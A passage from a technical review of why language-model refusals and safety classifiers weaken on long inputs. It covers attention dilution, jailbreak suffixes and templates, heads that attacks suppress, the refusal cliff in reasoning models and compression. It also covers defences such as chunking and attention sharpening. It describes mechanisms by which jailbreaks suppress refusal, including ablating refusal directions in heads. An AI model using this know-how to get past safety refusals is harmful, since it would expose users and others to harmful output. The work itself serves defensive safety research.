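The model's representation of the request stayed intact at the request's own tokens but weakened at the last token, where the researchers measured the refusal component. Any claim that the representation is intact therefore has to specify the token position. Dilution weakens the vector at the last token, where the model decides whether to refuse, so a weak signal there is not evidence against dilution, and a strong signal at the request's tokens doesn't show that the information reached the decision.

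The full attack is harder to interpret than the length experiment because a second model rewrites the harmful request in terms of the puzzle's variables and categories, which could weaken the encoding before any reasoning begins. The attack's success rates of 94% to 100% on four commercial models may therefore reflect a weaker encoding as well as any effect of the long reasoning.

LongGuard provides a second case, in the samples that put the harmful text first and all the filler after it. Chen and colleagues report that at 32,768 words, unsafe recall averaged 23% over all positions and was 17 points higher at the first and last positions than at the three middle ones. That implies averages of about 33% for the first and last positions and 16% for the middle ones. When the harmful text came last, recall was 31% in prompts and close to the middle positions' recall in responses, or about 26%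 overall. We estimate from these figures that recall was roughly 40% when the harmful text came first.

At 256 words, the same calculation gives about 75% for the two ends and 71% for the middle. So recall fell by about 35 points when the filler came after the harmful text and by about 55 points when the harmful text was in the middle. Damage to the encoding can't explain the 35-point drop. It could explain some of the extra 20 points lost in the middle, but so could the fact that the tokens just after a request at the start can attend to it almost undiluted and pass its content on.

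These figures are approximate because they assume equal numbers of samples at each position. Chen and colleagues also seem to have drawn different samples for each length, so they compare averages rather than longer and shorter versions of the same input. Some of the losses were unreadable outputs, which are a read-out failure.

Hiding the filler raised recall far more than amplifying the decision token's attention did, but position also affects how to interpret this gap. When filler comes before the harmful text, as it does in four of the five positions, hiding it also repairs the encoding of that text, which amplifying attention can't do. Comparing the two interventions only on samples with the harmful text first would remove this difference, because the encoding in those samples needs no repair.

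### Recognizing harm without refusing

Models can also recognize harm and comply anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last template token, turned the first finding into a score. At each of $L$ layers, they compared the vector $h^{(l)}$ at the instruction's last token with the average vectors for harmful and harmless instructions:

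$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

A positive score means the instruction lies closer to the harmful ones. In Llama-2, many harmful instructions that the model accepted still had positive scores, and harmless instructions that it refused had negative ones. The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in this model.

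The reply-inversion test, which appends a question about whether a prompt could cause harm, also works on harmful instructions, for which the correct answer is "Yes". When the researchers subtracted the harmfulness direction from Qwen2's vectors, the model's answer changed to "No". Subtracting the refusal direction didn't have this effect. A low refusal component in a long input therefore doesn't mean that the model represents the request as harmless.

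In a further experiment, the researchers separated recognition from refusal by changing the model instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned it on 50 to 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. The model began to accept other harmful instructions, but the harmfulness scores of those instructions hardly changed. The prompts contained no distractor text, so dilution can't explain the result. The failure came after the model had encoded harmfulness, though the experiment doesn't show whether training changed what the attention heads read or how later layers used it.

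Jailbreaks differ in which signal they affect. The researchers used the sign of the harmfulness score to classify prompts that had already got past each model:

| Model | Optimized suffix | Persuasive rewording | Jailbreak template | Plain harmful request that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

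*Share of harmful prompts that the harmfulness score classified correctly*

The score caught nearly all the suffix attacks, so these mostly suppressed refusal without stopping the model from recognizing the request as harmful. The score missed more of the persuasive rewordings, which change the text of the request itself and can make the model encode it as harmless.

These results don't guarantee that recognition survives in long inputs. In a short prompt, the last token of the instruction is also the last token of the request. If a user adds 30,000 words after the request, the last token of the message gets information about the request only through attention, as the decision token does. The harmfulness score at that position could then fall because of dilution, even though the vectors at the request haven't changed.

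### Heads that attacks suppress and heads that keep responding

An attack can leave some attention heads responding normally while making others work against refusal. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for both kinds in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. To calculate how much each head contributes to refusal, they took a refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backward through the head's value and output matrices. They compared these contributions on three sets of prompts: benign instructions, harmful instructions that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those harmful instructions. About 10,000 attempts produced only 176 pairs of refused and jailbroken prompts for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

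In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads in the first 13 layers clearly distinguished harmful from benign instructions. Under attack, 80 of these responded much as before, 17 contributed more to refusal, and 21 contributed less. Llama-2 had a similar split, with 43 heads responding much as before, 19 contributing more, and 20 contributing less. The heads that contributed less were mostly in layers 0 to 3, and those that contributed more were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

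Under attack, the refusal signal in the middle layers averaged 56% of its normal size in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered it by another 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. Yin and colleagues averaged absolute values, which count a contribution against refusal as much as one in favor, so the surviving signal may be less useful than these percentages suggest.

To test whether the suppressed heads matter, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests and subtracted a multiple of the refusal direction from the outputs of chosen heads. When they did this to eight of the suppressed heads, the share of harmful answers rose from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. When they did it to about 20 random heads, the share reached only 4.0% and 10.2%. But subtracting the direction can make a head contribute against refusal, whereas losing attention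 to the request only brings the request's contribution closer to zero. The test therefore shows that actively suppressing a few heads is enough for a jailbreak, but it doesn't establish whether weakening them by dilution is also enough.

The researchers also traced the heads' contributions back to individual tokens. With $a_k$ for the attention weight on token $k$, $v_k$ for its value vector and $r_v$ for the head's refusal direction, the tokens of the original request $H$ contribute

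$$C_H = \sum_{k \in H} a_k\,\frac{\langle v_k, r_v \rangle - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on benign prompts. The attack's own tokens contribute a matching sum, $C_J$. The request's contribution was about the same in both kinds of head, with medians within ±0.15. The attack's tokens contributed a median of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

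Dilution would shrink $C_H$ toward zero. In the suppressed heads, however, the main effect was a large negative $C_J$, which means the added text itself pushed against refusal. That seems specific to text that someone wrote or optimized to prevent refusal. There is no obvious reason why neutral filler would have as strong an effect, although a slight bias could add up over thousands of tokens.

Still, dilution could have been at work too, because comparing two kinds of head under the same attack can't reveal a loss that both share. Measuring $C_H$ in the same head with and without the attack would. (Yin and colleagues defined the two groups by whether their contributions fell or rose under attack, so a difference in the totals was inevitable. The new information is that it came from the attack's tokens.)

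The surviving signals were strong enough for Yin and colleagues to build a detector from a model's internal activations without further training. On SALAD-Bench, a test set that includes adversarial prompts, the detector had a macro-F1 score of 0.976 with Gemma 2B, compared with 0.270 for the model's own refusals. It worked less well with Llama-2 7B, averaging 0.752 over ten test sets. Evidence of harm can evidently persist inside a model that doesn't act on it, at least in inputs of ordinary length.

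### The refusal cliff

Some reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal throughout their reasoning and lose it just before they answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a probe trained on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last layer's vector at the final token, then applied at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose to about the same plateau as in well-aligned ones, then dropped at the few fixed tokens that close the reasoning section. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

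Competition from a few extra tokens can't produce a drop like this. Three more tokens after 2,000 tokens of reasoning get only about 0.15% of a head's attention weight if the head scores them like the rest. But the closing tokens have their own queries, so heads may attend to quite different text from those positions.

When the researchers zeroed the 3% of attention heads that most strongly suppress refusal there, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from about 32% to below 10% in two models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. In terms of the four stages, the request's influence seems to have reached the end of the reasoning, where other contributions then outweighed it.

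Dilution might still contribute to the cliff if some of these heads would otherwise attend to the request but now attend mostly to reasoning that favors compliance. The researchers also found that cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more frequent. The cut may have had this effect because it left fewer tokens to compete with the request, or because it removed reasoning that led toward compliance. Tracing each head's contribution back to its source tokens, as Yin and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

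It is also unclear whether the probe detects harm, refusal or both, because all the refused examples in its training data were harmful requests and the answered ones came from ordinary conversations. The high plateau might therefore show that the model recognizes harm during its reasoning, and the cliff might show that it doesn't turn this recognition into a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues observed the same combination in short prompts.

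The cliff looks quite different from the decline in Zhao, Fu and colleagues' length experiment, where the refusal component was already lower by the end of a long stretch of reasoning. This may be because the models in the cliff study reasoned about the harmful request and could keep mentioning it, while those in the length experiment reasoned about a puzzle.

Fine-tuning results fit the view that the missing step is small. Training on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs lowered harmful answers on JailbreakBench to 5.0% and 3.0% in the two models, nearly as low as the 2.5% and 1.0% from training on all 40,000. The other selection methods used at least 5,600 examples, so we can't tell whether 700 random examples would have worked as well.

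### When the encoding itself changes

Context compression provides a contrasting case, because it replaces the request's tokens before the model reads them. An encoder converts the text into a smaller set of vectors, and the model works from these. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested two encoders, one that always produces the same number of memory vectors (ICAE) and one whose output varies with the length of the text (ARC). They compressed each request in full and measured how often the model refused it:

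| Model and encoder | Nguyen and Lin's harmful prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 → 10.9% | 57.5 → 16.5% | 62.7 → 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5 → 9.0% | 28.5 → 23.5% | 42.9 → 31.5% |
| Llama-2 7B, ICAE | 97.4 → 85.9% | 99.0 → 77.0% | 99.6 → 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, ARC | 96.2 → 36.5% | 84.0 → 47.5% | 93.5 → 70.2% |

*Refusal rates for harmful prompts before and after compression*

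Refusals fell in every case, even though the researchers had added no distractor text. For the two models with ICAE, they also measured the refusal signal at the last prompt token. For harmful prompts, the signal went from clearly positive before compression to negative after it. This change could not be told apart from dilution by measuring only at that token.

Amplifying attention to the request should help if a head gives too little attention to a well-encoded request, but not if the request's vectors no longer trigger refusal, because the head would only receive more of the same vectors. Nguyen and Lin instead changed the compressed memory vectors. They calculated the average change caused by adding "(This violates your AI safety guidelines)" to a prompt, and shifted the vectors in that direction. At the strongest setting, Mistral's refusal rate returned to its original 57.5% on HarmBench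 and rose to 81.2% on AdvBench, above the original 62.7%.

This doesn't show that the lost signal was still there, because the shift adds a new cue to refuse. A second component, a simple classifier, is more informative. Nguyen and Lin trained it to estimate whether each memory vector contained unsafe intent, and scaled the shift by the result to avoid refusing safe prompts. Refusals of safe prompts then stayed near zero while refusals of harmful ones rose. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier could hardly have had this effect unless the compressed vectors still differed between harmful and safe requests.

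The compressed vectors seem to have kept the evidence of harm, but in a form that the model's refusal mechanism didn't respond to. A probe trained on compressed vectors would detect that evidence, while one trained on ordinary vectors might not. Long text in front of a request could conceivably change the request's encoding in the same way.

Nguyen and Lin's setup is deliberately severe, since most systems that use compression apply it to long documents and leave the user's message as ordinary text. Some of the lost refusals may also be cases where the model misunderstood the request and answered something else, which would count as a failure to refuse. They describe the encoders' reconstructions as faithful but give no scores for them.

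### Reading the harmful span at different lengths

Applying a probe to the harmful span as the surrounding text grows would directly test whether the added text weakens the span's encoding. Chen and colleagues measured attention, margins and verdicts, and Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured the refusal component at the last token, so neither study shows what such a probe would find. Kramár and colleagues came closer to this test with the Gemini probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens. That probe missed almost no long attacks, including some that came after long stretches of code, where the encoding could have weakened. But the results don't show whether the highest-scoring tokens belonged to the request.

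A researcher could test this by taking requests that a classifier flags correctly in short inputs and adding neutral text either entirely after the request or entirely before it. The model should keep its full cache and use the same position scaling at every length. The probe would read the last token of the request, and should be trained on both short and long inputs, including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in topic and wording. When the text comes after the request, the probe's reading must stay the same at every length, so this condition checks that the setup works. When the text comes before the request, a fall in the reading would suggest damage to the encoding.

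The next step would be to find out whether that damage matters. Where the classifier misses a request that comes after long text, there are two repairs to try:

- Replace the values that later tokens read from the request with those from the short input, but keep the attention weights from the long input. (Replacing the keys as well would change the weights and mix the two repairs together.)
- Keep the request's values as they are in the long input, and raise the attention on them to its level in the short input, from every later token and in every head.

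If restoring the attention brings back most of the correct verdicts and restoring the values brings back few, the request was well encoded but the model attended to it too little. The opposite result would suggest that the request was poorly encoded. If neither repair works alone but the two work together, the long text damaged both the attention and the encoding. If the two together also fail, the cause is more likely to be opposition at the decision token or a failure of read-out.

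The same repairs should leave harmless requests labeled "safe". If they don't, the intervention is pushing every verdict toward "unsafe" instead of restoring information about the request. In a chat model, the researcher would also need separate probes for harm and refusal at the decision token, since restoring attention might restore the representation of harm but not the refusal.

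## Restoring attention to the harmful request

A researcher must know which tokens state the harmful request to restore attention to them directly. Inputs to a deployed classifier don't come with those tokens labeled, so a practical remedy must increase the request's share of attention without locating it. Each remedy also tests the dilution claim, but some change so much else about the input that their success is weak evidence about attention.

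### Splitting the input into pieces

Chunking removes most of the text that competes with a harmful request for the classifier's attention. Chen and colleagues cut each input into pieces of a fixed number of words, ran the classifier on each piece separately, and flagged the input if the classifier labeled any piece unsafe. A request surrounded by 32,000 words of filler is then classified alongside a few hundred of them at most.

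They scored the results by F1, which combines unsafe recall $R$ with precision $P$, the percentage of flagged inputs that are truly unsafe:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Words per piece | F1, 256 words | F1, 32,768 words | False alarms, 256 words | False alarms, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chunking | 82.7 | 40.2 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| 512 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| 256 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 14.2% | 45.4% |
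| 128 | 81.9 | 77.4 | 17.8% | 57.7% |
| 64 | 81.5 | 76.1 | 21.8% | 75.5% |

*Averages over six classifiers. False alarms without chunking follow from the classifiers' safe recall.*

Chunking nearly doubles F1 at 32,768 words and costs about a point at 256. (Splitting can't account for that whole point, because a 256-word window leaves a 256-word input in one piece.)

The false alarms are a bigger problem. If each of $N$ harmless pieces has an independent chance $p$ of being flagged, the classifier flags the whole input with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 1\%$, that is 4% for 4 pieces and 72% for 128. Ordinary documents could well trigger more false alarms than the test inputs, whose filler contains no chunk that the screening classifiers had flagged.

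F1 understates the problem of added false alarms because 58% of the test inputs are unsafe. A classifier that flagged everything would score 73, only 5 points below the best result with chunking. The distance $d'$ between the bell curves for safe and unsafe inputs is a rough measure of how well classifiers tell the two apart. Calculated from the six-classifier averages, $d'$ without chunking falls from about 1.8 at 256 words to 0.4 at 32,768. When the 32,768-word inputs are split into 256-word pieces, the F1 score and false-alarm rate imply a recall of about 85% and a $d'$ of about 1.2. Chunking therefore restores roughly half of the lost ability to tell unsafe inputs from safe ones, and the rest of the rise in recall comes from flagging more inputs of both kinds.

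Chunking looks less worthwhile when harmful inputs are rare. Across all input lengths, with the piece size chosen for each length, it raised recall from about 54% to 84% and the false alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were harmful, chunking would catch about 30 more of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 more harmless inputs.

Chunking also misses harm that is spread over several pieces. With 256-word pieces, a boundary cuts a randomly placed 100-word request in two about 39% of the time. Overlapping the pieces would prevent such cuts but require more runs, and it wouldn't help with the scattered aims that Fu and colleagues tested, whose fragments can be thousands of words apart. Each piece may be harmless by itself, and flagging an input whenever one piece looks unsafe never combines evidence from two pieces. For example, whether advice to mix two liquids in equal parts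 is dangerous depends on which liquids an earlier piece named.

Chunking is a weak test of the mechanism because it changes too many things at once. It removes the competing tokens, but it also shortens the input, brings the request closer to the decision token, and removes earlier text that could have altered the request's encoding. Nearly every explanation of long-input failure predicts that chunking will help. It even helps where dilution can't be the main problem. In one attack, a long series of harmful example conversations precedes the request, so most of the input is harmful, yet chunking raised average recall from 73.6% to 100%. YuFeng-XGuard's recall rose from 10.6% to 100%, mostly because its outputs became readable again.

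### Short windows in an activation probe

The same idea works inside an activation probe, with fewer false alarms. Kramár and colleagues had found that probes that average over a whole input miss nearly all long attacks, while one that takes the highest-scoring token flags too many harmless inputs. The design they selected averages within windows of 10 consecutive tokens and then takes the highest window. For one head of the probe,

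$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

where $v_j$ is the evidence of an attack at token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A token competes with nine others, even in an input of a million tokens.

This probe, trained only on short inputs, missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless inputs. An ordinary softmax-weighted probe trained on long inputs works about as well, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the vectors for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

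Each window contains vectors from a model that has read everything before it, so the probe, unlike a classifier that reads a piece of text alone, can detect harm that depends on earlier text if the model has represented it. But taking a maximum can cause false alarms. A probe with 20 heads, each taking its own highest-scoring token, caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of long harmless inputs. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on short inputs, and the highest of a million scores tends to be larger than the highest of a thousand even when the input is harmless.

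The windows change only the probe's own averaging, so their success isn't evidence about Gemini's attention heads.

### Sharpening selected heads

Sharpening leaves the text alone and changes how a head divides its weight. Chen and colleagues applied it to the heads that most consistently favor the harmful span, dividing all of a head's scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

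This multiplies every score gap by $1/\tau$, so the mass on a request of $m$ tokens among $n$ distractor tokens becomes

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{n}{m}\,e^{-D/\tau}}$$

With a 20-token request, 10,000 distractor tokens and an attention-score gap of 4 between them, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 8 and raises the request's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.86. The method doesn't need the request to be labeled, but the head must already score the request above the distractors.

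Lowering the temperature helps less when even a few distractor tokens score as high as the request. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 distractor tokens do. The 20 request tokens then start with 0.07 of the attention, and a temperature of 0.5 raises their share only to 0.16. No temperature can raise it past 20/120, or 0.17, because tokens with equal scores always receive equal attention.

Sharpening is even more harmful when another token outscores the request, as an attention sink often does. If a sink scores 9.2 points above the ordinary distractors and the request scores 4 above them, the same temperature cuts the attention mass on the request from 0.05 to 0.0006. Sharpening therefore suits only heads without a dominant sink, and even a highly selective head may have one.

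Chen and colleagues tested both remedies on five sets of inputs:

| Test inputs | Measure | Unmodified | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LongGuard inputs | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Harmful example conversations before a request | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Request inside harmless text written by a model | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long responses from Qwen3Guard's test set | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
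| Long reasoning outputs from ReasoningShield's test set | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Sharpening produced an average gain of 12.6 points, compared with 21.8 for chunking. It raised the false alarm rate less than chunking did, from 16.9% to 21.9% on the LongGuard inputs. The best single setting for sharpening at 32,768 words was a temperature of 0.5 in 10% of the heads, which raised F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. A temperature of 0.1 in the same heads raised F1 only to 48.6, and it lowered F1 on 256-word inputs from 82.7 to 79.0. We'd expect this if stronger sharpening gives increasing weight to the wrong tokens.

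The figures in the table come from a procedure called routing, which chooses a setting based on the input's length. For each classifier, Chen and colleagues tried every setting at eight lengths, separately for prompts and responses, and recorded which gave the highest F1. The options included leaving the input unmodified. Routing first runs the classifier on the unmodified input. If the result is "unsafe", it is final. Otherwise, the classifier runs again with the setting recorded for that length. The researchers chose the settings using 70% of the LongGuard samples, and all five tests used other samples.

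Routing adds little to chunking. One fixed setting for chunking raised the average over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and full routing raised it to 83.6. At 32,768 words, routed chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single run, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. Most of sharpening's extra processing comes from reading the input twice. Sharpening also requires access to the model's internals, while chunking works on any classifier.

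Sharpening tests the mechanism better because it keeps the input length and the request's position the same. It acts on attention from every token in the chosen heads, so it can also help tokens that relay the request to the decision token. The earlier amplification experiment couldn't help those tokens because it changed only the decision token's attention.

Two results weaken the case. First, NemotronGuardV2 and V3 account for 73% of the total gain from sharpening, while the other four classifiers gained only 5.1 points on average. Both Nemotron models often give unreadable outputs on long inputs, so some of their gain may come from recovering the output format. Second, false alarms on the reasoning outputs fell from 24.9% to 15.8% with sharpening, even though routing never overturns a verdict of "unsafe". This is probably because unreadable outputs, which count as errors, became readable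 verdicts of "safe".

A stricter test would apply the same temperature to random heads and measure how much attention the harmful span receives before and after. If detection improved only where that attention increased, dilution would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Sharpening every head

Hu and colleagues sharpened all the heads of four chat models, but only within the prompt. With $M$ for a head's total attention on the prompt, the new weight on prompt token $i$ is

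$$a_i' = M\,\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad M = \sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_j$$

where $T$ is again a temperature below 1. Because $M$ stays fixed, the method can move weight from an attack's text to the request, but it can't recover weight that the prompt has lost to the model's own reasoning. It wouldn't directly reverse dilution in Zhao, Fu and colleagues' length experiment, for example, where the added text was reasoning.

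The test prompts came from four kinds of attack, and every prompt had succeeded against the unmodified models. With sharpening, 51% still succeeded on average, ranging from 28% in Gemma2-9B to 75% in Mistral-7B. The quality of ordinary answers dropped slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the average win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but reduced answer quality further.

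Attacks tuned to one version of a model often fail after any change to it, so Hu and colleagues also optimized attacks against the sharpened models. The average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Nearly all of the reduction came from models that were easy to attack without sharpening. Success fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack uses gradients, and a very sharp softmax has small gradients over most of its range, so sharpening may partly work by making the attack harder to optimize.

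Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the defense could block an attack in two ways. Sharpening may concentrate attention on the harmful request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate attention on the attack's text, so that the model misses what the user wants and writes something useless. Only the first would support the dilution claim. Counting explicit refusals separately from irrelevant answers would help distinguish the two.

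They also measured attention under two existing defenses. Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of tokens that seem critical to an attack, and SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt. As they strengthened either defense, attention to the request recovered and attacks succeeded less often. This fits the claim that lost attention helps attacks succeed, but damaging the attack's text also removes whatever that text contributed against refusal, which Yin and colleagues found could be large.

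### Steering attention toward relevant text

Experiments on question answering give a better idea of how much restoring attention can help. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, gave Llama-3.2-3B 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They picked the heads that attend most to the relevant document and changed that document's attention mass from $\pi$ to $\pi^{\gamma}$, rescaling the weights so that they still summed to 1. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 raises a mass of 0.20 to 0.85.

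Applying that exponent to 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% that the model scored when given only the relevant document. Applying a milder exponent to a similar number of random heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Lowering attention cut accuracy to as little as 32.0%, close to the 27.6% that the model scored without the relevant document.

Safety studies need the reverse test, which lowers attention instead of raising it. With the text unchanged, reducing attention to the document in 20 of the model's 672 heads was enough to make the model answer almost as if the document were missing. However, the largest exponent removes practically all of those heads' attention to the document, much more than the loss Chen and colleagues measured in classifiers.

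Since this intervention requires a label, Zhu and colleagues also trained two vectors for each head, $d_Q$ and $d_K$, that raise attention to the relevant document when added to the queries and keys. With $\beta$ for the strength, the score for token $i$ becomes

$$s_i' = \frac{(q + \beta d_Q)\cdot(k_i + \beta d_K)}{\sqrt{d}} = s_i + \frac{\beta\, d_Q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + c$$

The term $c$ collects everything that is the same for all tokens, so it cancels in the softmax. This means $d_K$ has no direct effect on the weights in this formula, though it would favor certain distances if the researchers added it before rotary encoding. The remaining term raises the scores of tokens whose keys resemble $d_Q$.

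In these prompts the question comes after the documents, so a document's keys can't encode whether it answers the question. The bonus can shift attention from the attention sink to document text in general, and the relevant document then gains most in the heads that already scored it highest. Consistent with this account, the extra attention came mainly from the sink, and attention to irrelevant documents also rose slightly.

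The best setting raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, about a quarter of the gain achieved with labels. When the researchers pushed the same heads too hard, accuracy fell to 45.8%. On a broader set of long-input tasks, they report that a push in one direction or the other improved 34 of 48 category averages. But they compared four settings with each baseline. If only noise separated the five scores, at least one setting would beat the baseline about 80% of the time, so 34 of 48 (71%) is not good evidence of a general benefit.

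Steering might suit safety better than it suits question answering. A model can often recognize a harmful passage from the passage itself, so the passage's keys could carry that information regardless of what comes later. A safety version would train $d_Q$ to match the keys of harmful text without also matching those of harmless text about the same subjects.

### Scaling scores with the length of the input

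A fixed temperature widens the score gap by a fixed factor, while the gap needed to hold a given share of attention grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, built this growth into the softmax by multiplying every score by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of visible tokens and $s$ is a number that each head learns:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{(s \ln n)\,z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s \ln n)\,z_j}} = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}}$$

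Here $z_i$ is the ordinary score. If a request of $m$ tokens has a gap $D$ and most of the $n$ tokens are distractors, the odds of attending to it are about

$$\frac{A}{1-A} \approx m\, n^{sD - 1}$$

When $D$ is larger than $1/s$, the request's share of attention grows with the input. When $D$ is smaller, the share still shrinks, but more slowly than with an ordinary softmax. Suppose we set $s$ so that the scores are unchanged at 1,000 tokens. With a gap of 4, our 20-token request's share then falls from 0.52 at 1,000 distractor tokens to 0.29 at 10,000 and 0.14 at 100,000. With an ordinary softmax, the shares would be 0.52, 0.10 and 0.01. A gap of 6.9 would keep the share constant at any length.

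The multiplier grows without limit, so the theorem that attention must eventually disperse no longer applies. But like sharpening, this method can't separate a request from distractor tokens that score equally high.

Nakanishi found support for the logarithm by letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models with the new softmax gave more attention to a hidden piece of information and retrieved it reasonably well in inputs about 10 times as long as those in training. Switching to the new softmax for the last eighth of pretraining gave much of the improvement in predicting long text. Switching after training, with no further adjustment, made the model worse on shorter text, which is discouraging for retrofitting an existing classifier.

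The benefit seems specific to inputs longer than the training data. Chiang and Cholak, who had proposed the same scaling in 2022, found that it had no significant effect on machine translation when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but helped significantly when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Safety classifiers are in much the same position as the model trained on short sentences, because their developers train them mainly on short text.

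Fading attention is only part of the difficulty with long inputs. In retrieval tests reported in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), log-length scaling helped with almost every method of encoding position, but results still depended on the method. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, cites later theoretical work showing that attention needs scaling of this order to stay sharp. It also describes a newer version of the scaling that adjusts its strength to the input's content. These experiments concern prediction and retrieval, so it is unknown whether the scaling would preserve refusals.

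### Safety training on long inputs

Training can widen the score gap without changing the softmax, if the training inputs are long enough to require a wide gap. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled about 17,000 long inputs with safe responses, averaging 40,900 tokens, and trained six chat models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on them. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about long texts. One option was an unsafe response that showed awareness of the harm, and another was a safe response that also recognized it.

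All six models chose the safe response more often after training, by 3.4 to 15.1 percentage points. The average gain was 7.7 points, but the share of answers that showed any awareness of harm rose by only 3.9 points. About half of the improvement therefore came from models responding safely to harm they would have recognized anyway. Restored attention should mainly improve recognition, so this part of the improvement probably has another cause.

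A control experiment separates the effect of long text from that of the safety examples. Huang and colleagues removed the long context from the training examples, kept the same questions and answers, and mixed them with general long-input training data. The table gives the percentage of safe responses:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Safety examples without the context, plus general long data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
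| Safety examples with the context, plus general long data | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The shortened examples produced more than 60% of the gain, and the long context added another 4 to 5 points. This is consistent with attention heads learning to keep a wider gap, but the long examples also teach models to use a document when deciding whether a question is harmful. Measuring attention would help separate these two explanations, but Huang and colleagues didn't do so.

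The gains persisted at limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the 32,000 used in training. This is a modest result because the test samples average only 41,900 tokens. The researchers cut text from the middle of any sample that exceeded the limit, so a higher limit only restores the text they had cut. Without the training, five of the six models scored about the same or better at the higher limits, so there was little loss to repair. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which fell from 48.8% at 32,000 tokens to 43.7% at 128,000 without the training and scored 52.1% at 128,000 with it.

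Training helped least with harmful passages hidden in otherwise harmless text, the inputs that most resemble those in LongGuard. Safe responses to these inputs rose by an average of 2.1 points, but fell by 9 points in Llama-3.2-3B. When the harm was in the question or filled the whole text, the average gain was over 11 points. The training data had five tasks with harmful questions and only two with hidden passages, so more examples of hidden passages might narrow the difference.
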